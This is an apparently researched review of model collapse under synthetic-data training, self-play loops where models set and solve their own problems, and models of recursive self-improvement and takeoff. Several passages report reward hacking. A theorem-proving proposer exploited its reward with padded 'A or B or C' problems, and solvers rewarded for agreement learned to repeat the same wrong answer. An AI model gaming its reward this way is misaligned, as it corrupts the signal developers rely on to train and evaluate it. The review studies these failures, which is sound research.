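Small language models behaved similarly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a new model from scratch in every round on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The "real" data here was therefore also model-generated, but it came from outside the loop. A 9-million-parameter version of GPT-2 started with a loss of 1.82 (a perplexity of 6.2). With replacement, the loss rose to 2.39 for the fourth model and 2.91 for the tenth (a perplexity of 18). With a growing set of purely synthetic stories, the fourth model's loss was 2.18. With accumulation, it was 1.74, slightly better than the first model's. The pattern was the same for Llama-style models with 12 to 126 million parameters.

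Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which makes a model favour its most likely words, raised the tenth model's loss from 2.91 to 9.85 when new stories replaced the old training data. When new stories were added to the old data instead, the fourth model's loss was 1.75, almost the same as at temperature 1.0. Keeping the original stories in the training set thus protected the models even from heavily biased output.

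The protection was weaker for pictures of faces. When synthetic faces replaced the real ones, the image generators eventually drew nearly the same face every time. When synthetic faces were added to the real ones instead, the error still rose, though much more slowly, and glasses and other accessories stopped appearing in new faces. The generators could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, so they could still represent this rare feature.

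### Can a small share of synthetic data do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion: even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They also studied linear regression, but with a single round of mixing. A share p of the n training examples has answers from a faulty source. When there are many more examples than inputs, the test error is roughly

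σ²d/n + p²c²

where c² is the average squared difference between the faulty answers and the true ones. More data shrinks the first term but not the second.

Whether the effect is noticeable depends on the share of synthetic data and the number of examples per input. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 1% share sets an error floor of 0.0001, and the first term doesn't fall to that level until there are 10,000 examples per input. A 10% share raises the floor to 0.01, which the first term reaches with only 100 examples per input.

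This result doesn't contradict the bound for accumulating data, because the two analyses make different assumptions about the quality of the synthetic answers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues take the answers from a model fitted to T examples, so they improve as T grows. Dohmatob and colleagues assume the answers stay equally bad however much data there is, as if a developer kept using one flawed generator, so training on more of them only makes the next model learn the flaw more precisely.

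The two groups also mean different things by collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that keeps growing, while Dohmatob and colleagues mean that more data stops helping. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines collapse more broadly, as performance getting worse when developers train successive models on increasing amounts of synthetic data. A model whose error levels off 64% above where it started has collapsed by this broader definition but not by the one Gerstgrasser and colleagues use.

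The evidence for a floor in language models is still indirect. Dohmatob and colleagues trained models on a mix of real stories and stories generated by a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from more training data. They expect a plateau eventually, but their runs had not reached one. When they trained models on synthetic stories alone, larger models did better than smaller ones up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion. This fits their prediction that a larger model can learn a generator's flaws more thoroughly.

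### How much fresh data is enough?

Web data usually mixes some new human writing with synthetic text, and developers often can't tell them apart. Turgeman and Tirer studied this using bell curves. In each round, they add a mix of real data and samples from the latest fitted curve to the pool, then fit a new curve to the whole pool without distinguishing real data from synthetic.

In each round, newly added real data makes up some fraction of the whole pool. The fitted curve converges to the truth if the sum of these fractions over all rounds grows without limit, and doesn't if the sum is finite.

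With batches of equal size, the batch added in round t makes up about 1/t of the pool. If a constant share r of every batch is real, the sum is about r(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit however small r is, so even 1% real data is enough in the long run. The real share can also shrink towards zero, but only very slowly. The curve still converges if the share falls in proportion to 1/ln t. A fall in proportion to 1/√t is too fast, because the terms of the sum become 1/t^1.5, the total is finite, and some error remains forever.

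However, improvement can be very slow when most of the data is synthetic. As long as synthetic data makes up less than half of each batch, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data, just as with purely real data. At 90% synthetic it takes 32 times as much, and at 99% about 10^15 times. The error can also rise at first. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulated setting, with 20 real samples at the start and 10 added each round, the squared error at 90% synthetic rose by 25% before it began to fall. A model that gets worse over the first few rounds therefore won't necessarily collapse.

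Other 2026 results are less encouraging about small shares of real data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier studies implied, and that a small fixed proportion isn't enough. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) examines image generators trained on a mixture of fresh real data and the previous model's output. These generators create a picture by removing noise step by step, and stopping slightly early is enough on its own to make them drift steadily away from the real data. The bell-curve result assumes a model that can represent the true distribution exactly and samples without bias, so it is best read as a minimum requirement.

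### Repeated self-training on larger models

Most of these experiments used very small models. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used open language models from the OLMo-2 family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and was then trained on them. It started each passage either without a prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. The table gives the average score on six standard tests when the model started without a prompt.

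| Round | OLMo-2 7B | OLMo-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 59.9 | 65.3 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 64.5 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 64.2 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 63.6 |

The losses are small, but the average fell in every round with both models and all three ways of starting a passage. Training on a billion tokens of real text instead raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3, so extra training itself didn't cause the losses.

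Nakamura and colleagues also tried filtering the smaller model's output by how predictable it was to that model. They generated three times as much text as they needed and trained on the most predictable, middle or least predictable third. After one round, none of the three versions beat the original model. They also found no clear relationship between the variety of the synthetic text and the test scores. Poor quality is a more likely explanation, since GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred real text to the smaller model's text as training material in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third.

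The text deteriorated much faster than the test scores, probably because each round continued training the same model, which retained most of what it had learned from trillions of tokens of real text. The models in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' study started from scratch each time, so they had no earlier learning to retain. Three rounds are too few to show whether the decline would level off.

### Gradual or abrupt?

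Collapse is gradual on average, and the damage per round is often greatest at the start. When new synthetic data replaced the earlier data each round, the small GPT-2 model's loss rose by about 0.19 a round up to the fourth model and by about 0.09 a round after that. In an extreme example, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error of a model that generates the shapes of molecules jumped in the first round of training on synthetic data and then hardly changed. None of these experiments showed a long stable period followed by a sudden breakdown.

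If collapse builds up from similar small steps, measuring one step should make it possible to predict. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) tested this in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. Their models trained on 128 examples per round, some real and some from the previous model, with random noise added to part of the synthetic data. A run failed if, after six rounds, the most typical members of a rare group had fallen below half their true share. They measured how a model's output depends on the number of rare examples in its training set, then calculated how that number would change from round to round. In one setting they forecast failure in 25.6% of runs, and 26.4% failed. The average forecast error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points for nine of the ten types of model tested on simple two-dimensional data. It was 16.4 points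 for the tenth, because its behaviour kept changing over the rounds.

However, a gradual loss can be easy to miss. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on small pictures of clothing in which bags were the rare group. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their true share. The added noise had made the classifier count pictures of other items as bags and had made the real bags less typical, so a developer who only counted bags would have missed the loss.

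A model can lose an individual case abruptly even when the average changes slowly, for example when a rare phrase doesn't appear in the next training set. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, describe a similar threshold in statistics. Researchers with thousands of possible variables often rank them by how well each predicts the outcome and keep only the top few. When earlier models supply the outcomes, the gap between relevant and irrelevant variables can shrink over successive rounds until a relevant one drops below the cut-off. The final model then can't use that variable, however well the researchers fit it. Zhang and Chen saw the selected variables drift in this way in a dataset with 4,088 gene measurements from 71 samples. Accumulating data helps here only if the relevant variables still rank above the irrelevant ones in the pooled data.

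In theory, an entire model can also collapse at once. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) constructs a case in which the first model is excellent but the second can be badly wrong, even though the training set still contains all the real data. The real data is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model is almost right but puts a tiny probability, about 1/(4n), on values between 2 and 3. When it generates n samples, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one falls there. The next model can then put an extremely narrow spike on that stray value. The spike makes the training data much more probable under the model, so maximum likelihood training selects it, even though it distorts the rest of the distribution.

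Barzilai and Shamir's constructions, which they call artificial, depend on tiny changes in a model's parameters causing huge changes in its output. They proved that accumulation keeps every model close to the truth with high probability when small changes in the parameters have only small effects and a few other standard conditions hold. The data needed per round grows very slowly with the number of rounds, increasing at most about 16 times between a thousand rounds and a million. Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately. A sudden collapse of a whole model is therefore possible but looks unlikely while the original data remains in the pool.

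### Does avoiding collapse mean improving?

Avoiding collapse usually means only that the model lost little. In the regression with accumulating data, the first model is the best, and later models have up to 64% more error. If all n batches had been real, the error would have fallen to 1/n of the first model's. Similarly, Turgeman and Tirer proved that for bell curves, the squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its starting value if no new real data arrives. They also trained an image generator on a growing pool of small photographs and its own pictures. When every new picture was synthetic, its quality score never beat the starting score, though it didn't keep getting worse. The score improved when some of the new pictures were real.

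Even then, the improvement came from the real data. In Turgeman and Tirer's calculations, a pool of a million samples that is 90% synthetic estimates the mean about as well as a hundred real samples would. Identifying the 100,000 real samples and discarding the rest would do about a thousand times better by that measure.

Extra training probably explains much of the gain in the language models that improved slightly under accumulation. Each model passed through its training set only once, so the fourth trained on four times as much text as the first. With a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28 by the fourth model. Three passes through the same real stories, with no synthetic text, lowered it to 1.99.

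A model that has fitted the noise in its data too closely can improve without new information by training on its own smoother predictions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this helps at first, but that after enough repetitions the predictions shrink to zero.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that language models reported to improve themselves owe their gains to the people who designed the prompts and filters and chose the tasks. They didn't test any such system, so the conclusion goes beyond their evidence, but it fits the mathematics. Text sampled from a model contains no information about the world that the model didn't already have. New human writing adds such information, and so do a verifier's judgements if the verifier is accurate enough.

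## How far can language models improve on problems they set themselves?

When a proposer sets problems and a solver attempts them, a verifier's judgements can add new information to the training loop. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, such loops raised average test scores by roughly 2 to 13 points. Most of the gain came early, and scores then usually levelled off or fell. One much longer run kept finding new mathematical proofs over 200 rounds. The models in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so larger ones may behave differently.

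### Problems of middling difficulty

In the most common training method, the solver makes several attempts at each problem, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the scores are all equal and the solver learns nothing from that problem. When the solver succeeds with probability p, the variance of its scores is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 50% to 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 1%. A useful proposer therefore has to keep writing harder problems as the solver improves, without making them impossible.

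In Absolute Zero, the loop that uses Python puzzles, the proposer gets a few earlier problems from a stored pool and has to write a different one. The pool starts with a single program that returns its input unchanged. The system runs each new program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ or if it uses a forbidden package. If a batch has too few new problems for the solver, the system adds old ones from the pool. A single update then trains the model as both proposer and solver, comparing each reward with the average for the same role and type of task.

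The proposer earns the solver's failure rate, or nothing if every attempt fails. With eight attempts, its expected reward for a problem that the solver gets right with probability p is therefore

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The second term removes the reward for problems on which all eight attempts fail. The expression is largest at p = 0.26, so this reward favours problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

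Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed Python as well. Their proposer writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, the solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the answer key. If a share s of the answers match the key, the proposer's reward is

1 − 2|s − 1/2|

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. A question on which five of ten answers match earns 1 before the penalty, one with seven matches earns 0.6, and one with ten earns nothing.

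The proposer and solver start as copies of the same model but train separately. In each round, the proposer trains for five steps and then writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven answers match, and the solver trains on them for 15 steps. Because s measures agreement rather than correctness, a question can earn the full reward because it is ambiguous, and the solver can learn to repeat a common mistake.

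### Gains that came mostly in the first round

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of the same coding model with Absolute Zero. Average scores on standard coding and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter version, 10.2 for the 7-billion and 13.2 for the 14-billion. On tasks like those in training, the two larger versions were still improving after 200 steps, while the smallest had apparently stopped improving.

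R-Zero's gains were more front-loaded. The *R-Zero* project page gives average scores on mathematics tests after each round:

| Round | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 |

More than three quarters of each model's total gain came in the first round, and later rounds added smaller gains. With only one score per round, the results don't show whether the first gain was sudden or gradual within that round.

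In a fourth round, the smaller model's score fell to 46.5, still above its starting point. Huang and colleagues found the same rise and fall in models of other sizes, with smaller models declining earlier. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round. Wang, Li and colleagues reran R-Zero for 15 rounds with the 4-billion-parameter model in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026). Accuracy peaked in round 4, stayed roughly level, and began to decline in round 9. The length of the plateau evidently depends on details of the set-up, but more rounds didn't bring a second rise.

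A related method, in which models label problems for themselves, gave similar results. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, and that further rounds improved it very little or lowered it.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from learning to set better problems. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve problems, not to propose them, the 7-billion-parameter general model gained 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 for the full method. In R-Zero, questions from an untrained proposer gave the 8-billion-parameter model about half of its eventual gain, but the 4-billion-parameter model only about a quarter.

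### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

Bailey and colleagues ran their Lean loop for 200 rounds because they suspected that earlier runs had been too short to reveal the main problem, which is that a proposer eventually learns to exploit its reward. The proposer, the solver and the grader of problem quality all started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to write Lean proofs.

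In each round, the solver attempts all 3,323 statements and the proposer's easier versions of the unproved ones. It then trains only on its correct proofs of problems it solved in at most half its attempts, so that easy problems don't dominate the training data.

The proposer's difficulty score is zero for problems the solver never solves and for the easiest 30% of each batch. For other problems, it is 1 minus the solver's success rate. The grader rates relevance to the original statement from 0 to 5, adds 2 minus a complexity rating, and adds another point if no assumption is redundant. A very complex conclusion gets zero regardless of its relevance. The proposer's reward, before rescaling, is the difficulty score times the grader's score. For example, a problem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant assumptions gets 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 from the grader. If the solver proves it in two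 of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5.

The researchers influenced this grader considerably. They watched a long test run, noted the flaws in the proposed problems, and rewrote the grader's instructions to penalise those flaws.

The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 3,323 statements, without any proposed problems. Self-play passed the baseline's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own ceiling, estimated from the sigmoid fit, was 7% higher. The baseline left 1,346 statements unproved after 4 million attempts. Self-play had proved almost 10% of these after 8 million attempts, including attempts at the proposed problems. Its progress on them was steady from the start, with no sudden breakthrough.

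The 7-billion-parameter model also eventually proved more statements than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did with four attempts per statement. This comparison favors the smaller model, because its total includes every statement it proved in any of 200 rounds. It made eight attempts per statement in each round, or 1,600 in total, and was trained between rounds. Extra attempts don't explain the whole result, though, because self-play also beat repeated sampling from the original model.

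Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | Estimated ceiling of 67.1% |
| No quality grade | Estimated ceiling of 65.5% |
| Proposer never trained | Better than ordinary training, worse than both versions above |
| Proposer not shown the unproved statements, no quality grade | No better than ordinary training |

Without the quality grade, the proposer began to write far more problems that the solver could sometimes prove. But over 80% of them had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", often joining unrelated claims, compared with under 10% of the original statements. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. These problems scored well on difficulty but taught the solver little that helped with the original statements.

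The proposer exploited its reward, but the measured loss was small. The two ceilings differ by 1.6 percentage points, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1. Showing the proposer which statements still needed proofs mattered more. Without that information, it produced many problems of suitable difficulty, but they didn't help with the original statements.

Bailey and colleagues also compared their method with STP, a self-play theorem prover that Dong and Ma introduced in 2025. STP's proposer starts from statements that the solver has already proved. Bailey and colleagues' method overtook STP after about a million attempts and kept the lead, so a shorter comparison would have ranked STP higher.

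A newer method, described in *CompassPlay* (2026), rewards the proposer for problems that would change the solver's parameters in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems, instead of rewarding difficulty. In Lean, this produced as many proofs as a difficulty reward did in 150 rounds, with 40% fewer GPU-hours. At first, however, the proposer learned to copy the reference problems it had seen, and the researchers had to add a reward for novelty. It is also unclear from this result whether the method can eventually produce more proofs than a difficulty reward can.

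### Does the solver catch up with its verifier?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these plateaus. Sun and colleagues (2026) attribute self-improvement to the gap between how well a model solves problems and how well it verifies solutions. If they are right, gains should shrink as the model's solving catches up with its verification.

R-Zero offers a rough test, because its verifier is a vote among the solver's own answers. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The vote was right on 79%, 69% and 63% of them in successive rounds. Each round's solver was right on 59%, 51.5% and 50.5% of the same questions. The vote's lead over the solver shrank from 20 points to 12.5. That fits the explanation, although part of the change could be chance, with only 200 questions per round.

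But the lead was still substantial just before the scores fell, and a closing gap should produce a plateau rather than a decline. The decline might instead come from incorrect answer labels, which became more common as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause. The 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were. This rules out a single threshold for all models, but bad labels could still contribute to the decline, since smaller models may tolerate fewer errors.

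R-Zero did worse when one model both wrote and answered the questions. The score peaked after the first round, and by the third, the vote used to set the answer key was right on only 33% of questions, compared with 49% for separate models. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but Python supplies the answers, so the model's confidence can't affect the answer key.

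This explanation fits the theorem-proving runs less well. Lean accepts only valid proofs, however good the solver becomes, so the gap remains as long as some provable statement is unproved. Ordinary training still stalled. An accurate verifier can identify which attempts worked, but it can't produce a first success when every attempt at a problem fails.

### Running out of things to learn

A second explanation is that the problems stop containing anything the solver can learn. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, define this in terms of compression. Suppose we want the shortest description of a dataset X, using a model P that is small and fast enough for the learner. We choose P to minimise

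|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the model's own description and the second term is the average amount of information needed to specify the data once we have the model. The first part measures reusable structure, and the second measures what still looks random.

A model can learn almost nothing from a thousand problems that ask for the output of a program that returns its input. Nor can it learn much structure from a thousand random strings, because even a larger model wouldn't predict them any better. Useful problems fall between these extremes, and which ones are useful depends on the learner, since a pattern that looks random to a small model may be learnable by a large one. This fits the results of Absolute Zero, where bigger models gained more, and R-Zero, where they peaked later. Liu and colleagues conclude that a loop needs growing capacity and new material from outside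 to keep improving.

Wang and colleagues turned a related idea into a measurement. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how badly it predicts the next round's text, and subtract how badly it predicts the text it trained on. If the small model fits perfectly, this difference equals

KL(new ‖ old) + H(new) − H(old)

Here H is the average unpredictability of a round's text, and KL is the extra error from predicting the new text with a model of the old text.

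In the 15-round rerun of R-Zero, this measure reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked and six before it began to decline. Four better-known measures, including the variety of the wording and the randomness of the solver's choices, fluctuated and did not predict the decline. Wang and colleagues therefore propose stopping training once the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. They report a similar pattern in five other methods.

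This is the best evidence that a plateau can be predicted, but the measure can be misleading. Suppose one round contains four equally common kinds of problem, so that identifying the kind takes 2 bits. If the next round contains only two of the four, the old model still needs 2 bits to identify the kind of each problem, so the measured gain is zero even though the mix has changed. Gibberish would score as new because it is hard to predict. A proposer that alternated between algebra and geometry would also seem to produce new material every round, because the measure compares each round only with the one before. Novelty in this sense is related to Liu and colleagues' learnable structure but distinct from it.

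Outside material makes proposed problems more varied. Yu and colleagues asked several models for 1,000 tasks each and estimated the effective number of distinct kinds. Without examples, the estimate for the most varied set was 12. With examples drawn from across a set of 175 human-written tasks, the estimate reached 29, higher than the 20 for the human-written set itself. They didn't test whether a solver trained on the more varied tasks improves for longer. Bailey and colleagues' results suggest variety alone wouldn't be enough, since their proposer had to see the unproved statements before its problems helped.

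### The filter or the reward?

Most attempts to stabilise self-play change the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of problems admitted to the training set matters more. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of Python programs it had written. Their strict filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

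They combined this filter with different rewards. The solver's reward depended on either matching Python's output or agreeing with the model's other answers to the same problem. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver failed, judged against either Python's output or the answer the proposer had claimed. They then repeated the experiment in a tiny arithmetic language in which every valid program has exactly one whole-number answer. The last two columns show test accuracy.

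| Filter | Proposer judged by | Solver judged by | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Truth | Truth | 71% | 61% |
| On | Truth | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Truth | Truth | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Truth | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Truth | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

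With the filter on, even a solver that never saw a correct answer during training improved almost as much as the others. Every Python run fell to nearly zero when the filter was turned off.

Training collapsed in two ways. When a solver is judged by whether its answers agree, it can earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time, and it learns to do this most easily on confusing problems. When a solver is judged by Python's output, the training set fills with programs whose output depends on chance or on how a number is displayed, so the recorded answer is partly arbitrary.

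Judging the proposer against ground truth made the first kind of collapse happen faster. Pu and colleagues explain that such a proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's answers quickly come to agree with each other. Improving one part of the loop can therefore make another part fail sooner.

Their conclusion that the filter matters more than the reward needs some qualification. The strict filter is itself a verifier, since it runs every program in Python, so even the agreement-based runs used information from outside the model. In the tiny language, where no program is ambiguous, a solver graded against the true answers stayed near its starting accuracy without the filter. The main requirement seems to be that problems have definite answers, which either a filter or the choice of language can ensure.

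R-Zero has no such filter and rewards agreement, yet its scores fell by only a few points. One likely reason is that it throws out questions on which eight or more of the ten answers agree, so a solver that always gave the same answer would have no questions left to train on.

Pu and colleagues also admitted some of the failed programs, rewarding the solver based on agreement and the proposer based on its own claims. Admitting 5% of them hardly changed test accuracy (67.4% to 66.8%), although during training the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy jumped from 16 to 44 points. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% were admitted, but only 0.4% when 40% were. This sharp threshold separates runs with different settings and is not a sudden change within a run. At 40%, a broader average that included other kinds of task was still slightly above its starting level, so someone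 watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

In these runs, however, a shortage of suitable new problems explains the plateau better than the filter does, which fits Liu and colleagues' argument. With the strict filter and both rewards based on ground truth, the model learned quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 by reusing old problems, and then stopped. In a strict-filter run that rewarded the solver for agreement, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training set late in training, mainly because few were of suitable difficulty. Admitting 5% of the failed programs after step 150 didn't help, as accuracy was 42% by step 450, compared with 67% in a run that kept the strict filter.

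### When every attempt is the same

A solver can also stall the loop by becoming too predictable. If a solver has a 50% chance of proving a statement and its eight attempts are independent, the chance that all succeed or all fail is 2 in 256, or under 1%. If its attempts are nearly identical, they almost always succeed or fail together, so the proposer almost never gets a reward, whatever it writes.

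When Bailey and colleagues switched the solver to CISPO, a widely used type of update that compares attempts within a group, the solver's entropy (a measure of how varied its choices are) fell rapidly. Success rates clustered at 0% and 100%, and the proposer stopped learning. The estimated ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without proposed problems. With their own update, entropy stayed stable and the proposer kept improving.

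Loss of variety is therefore enough to cause a plateau, but it doesn't cause every one. In the long R-Zero run, the randomness of the solver's choices did not clearly predict the coming decline. Models can also lose variety in what they write about. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes conversations between copies of a language model that drift towards the same few patterns whatever the starting topic.

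A model's performance can rise and then collapse even when the problems never change. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of programming tasks, using an automatic grader to mark the solutions. In one run, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt went from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, the steepest rise in any of these experiments, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

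That was a single run, chosen to illustrate the pattern, but Lin found smaller rises and falls across several runs and two model sizes. These runs trained in blocks of 20 steps, each starting from the model the previous block ended with. Switching to GRPO, a common alternative update method, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's final score from about 12% to 21%, but with either method scores fell by about 17 points from a block's peak to its end. Penalties for moving too far from the earlier model didn't prevent the collapse either.

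The tasks were fixed and graded automatically, so a bad proposer can't have caused these falls. Lin thinks training first strengthens useful habits the model already had, then narrows its behavior until it loses more general ones. Ending each block soon after the expected peak, and continuing from the best saved version, raised the final score to 22%. A brief, steep gain can therefore come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without a proposer that keeps making the problems harder.

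### Transfer to other tasks

Training on self-set problems can also improve performance on other kinds of tasks. Absolute Zero's problems were all Python puzzles, yet the 7-billion-parameter general model gained 10.9 points on mathematics tests and its coding version gained 15.2. Models that other researchers had trained on human-written coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. In R-Zero, three rounds of training on mathematics questions raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on broader reasoning tests from 26.3 to 31.2.

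Some of this improvement probably comes from ability the models already had but didn't use reliably. Absolute Zero started from base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. The instruction-following version of the same 7-billion-parameter general model averages 46.7 on Zhao and colleagues' tests, and the base model reached 46.8 after self-play. Self-play thus matched the developer's own later training without using human-written problems, which is impressive but doesn't show that it can reach a level other training can't. Huang and colleagues also found that the 4-billion-parameter model scored 2.35 points higher after training on human-labelled problems if it had first been trained with R-Zero.

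Problems can also come from games. SPIRAL, a 2025 system in which language models play simple games against each other, also improved their reasoning outside those games. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (September 2026) applies self-play to pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, which normally uses enormous amounts of human text. The model's loss on natural data fell smoothly and predictably as self-play compute increased, with neither the early step seen in R-Zero nor the rise and fall in Lin's runs.

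## What could make such a loop take off suddenly?

Most of the loops described so far improved steadily, stalled or got worse. A loop could take off suddenly if each round's gain made the next one larger, if a verifier became just accurate enough to be useful, or if a model finally solved a few problems it had always failed. In experiments on language models, only the last has produced clear jumps, and only on narrow kinds of problems. The way researchers score a model can also make steady progress look like a jump.

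### Gains that feed the next gain

Suppose the first round of a loop raises a score by 5 points, and each later round gains r times as much as the one before. The total gain approaches 5/(1 − r) points if r is below 1 and grows without limit if r is above 1.

| Rounds | Total gain at r = 0.8 | At r = 0.95 | At r = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 14.3 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 22.3 | 40.1 | 62.9 |
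| 50 | 25.0 | 92.3 | 1,047 |
| Long run | 25 | 100 | no limit |

After three rounds, the loops with r = 0.95 and r = 1.05 are only 1.5 points apart. On a test of 500 questions, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about 2 points, so a developer couldn't tell which loop would level off. Growth without limit can also be gradual. At r = 1.05, the gain per round takes about 14 rounds to double. A takeoff that surprised people would need either an r well above 1 or very short rounds.

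This is only an illustration, and real loops don't seem to have a constant r. For R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model, r was about 0.05 from the first round to the second and 2.3 from the second to the third, and then its score fell in the fourth round. Scores like these also can't exceed 100%, so r has to fall eventually, however capable the model becomes.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, built a more realistic model in which AI systems help with the research that produces their successors. His counterpart to r is

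R = χa/σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research; χ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing, training and deployment; and σ is how much harder further progress becomes as the easier discoveries run out. Suppose an improvement could make research 10% more productive, half of that boost reaches the next system, and the next improvement is 4% harder to find. Then R = 0.5 × 10/4 = 1.25. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

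In this model, extra computers or researchers speed up progress without changing R. Fast progress at AI companies therefore wouldn't prove that R is above 1, and R could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration. R could also exceed 1 for a whole industry while staying below 1 within every company. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own work and gets another 0.4 from the other's improvements. If both start with the same improvement, it grows by a factor of 1.1 per cycle.

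In the same model, R above 1 might not lead to an explosion, for two reasons. An improvement can't grow by more than a factor of R per development cycle, however much research happens in parallel. Also, σ rises as a line of research nears its limits, which eventually pushes R back below 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06, and falls below 1 again well before AI reaches his threshold for general intelligence. AI still reaches that threshold in 13 years, compared with 24 years without any feedback. In his most extreme scenario, the parameter a is five times as large, and the time from general intelligence to superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to less than six months.

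These figures show only what follows from Burtsev's assumptions. He chose the values to illustrate different outcomes and says that nobody has direct empirical estimates of the main ones, including a.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could help researchers get such estimates. In it, a model improves its own training data, its weights and the software around it, and also rewrites the procedure that proposes these changes. Researchers could run the old and new procedures from the same starting point and compare the gains. This comparison wouldn't give r, though, because r compares successive rounds. Each round starts from a better system, which may be harder to improve. Running both procedures from the same point leaves out this growing difficulty, σ in Burtsev's formula.

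### A verifier that is just good enough

A verifier can make many mistakes and still be useful. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how many. In their theory, a model gives each example one of two possible labels and gets a share p of them wrong. A verifier keeps each correct label with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ, and a new model trains on what remains. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which means that

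p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues call the right-hand side the breakdown point, p*. With no filter, φ and ψ are equal and p* is 0.5. If a verifier keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, p* is 0.75, so filtering works even when almost three quarters of the original labels are wrong.

Feng and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, the new model is always right if p is below p* and always wrong if p is above it. A tiny majority of correct labels is enough because the errors average out, but with a tiny majority of wrong labels, the model learns to give the opposite label every time. In simulations with simple classifiers, accuracy also switched abruptly at the predicted threshold.

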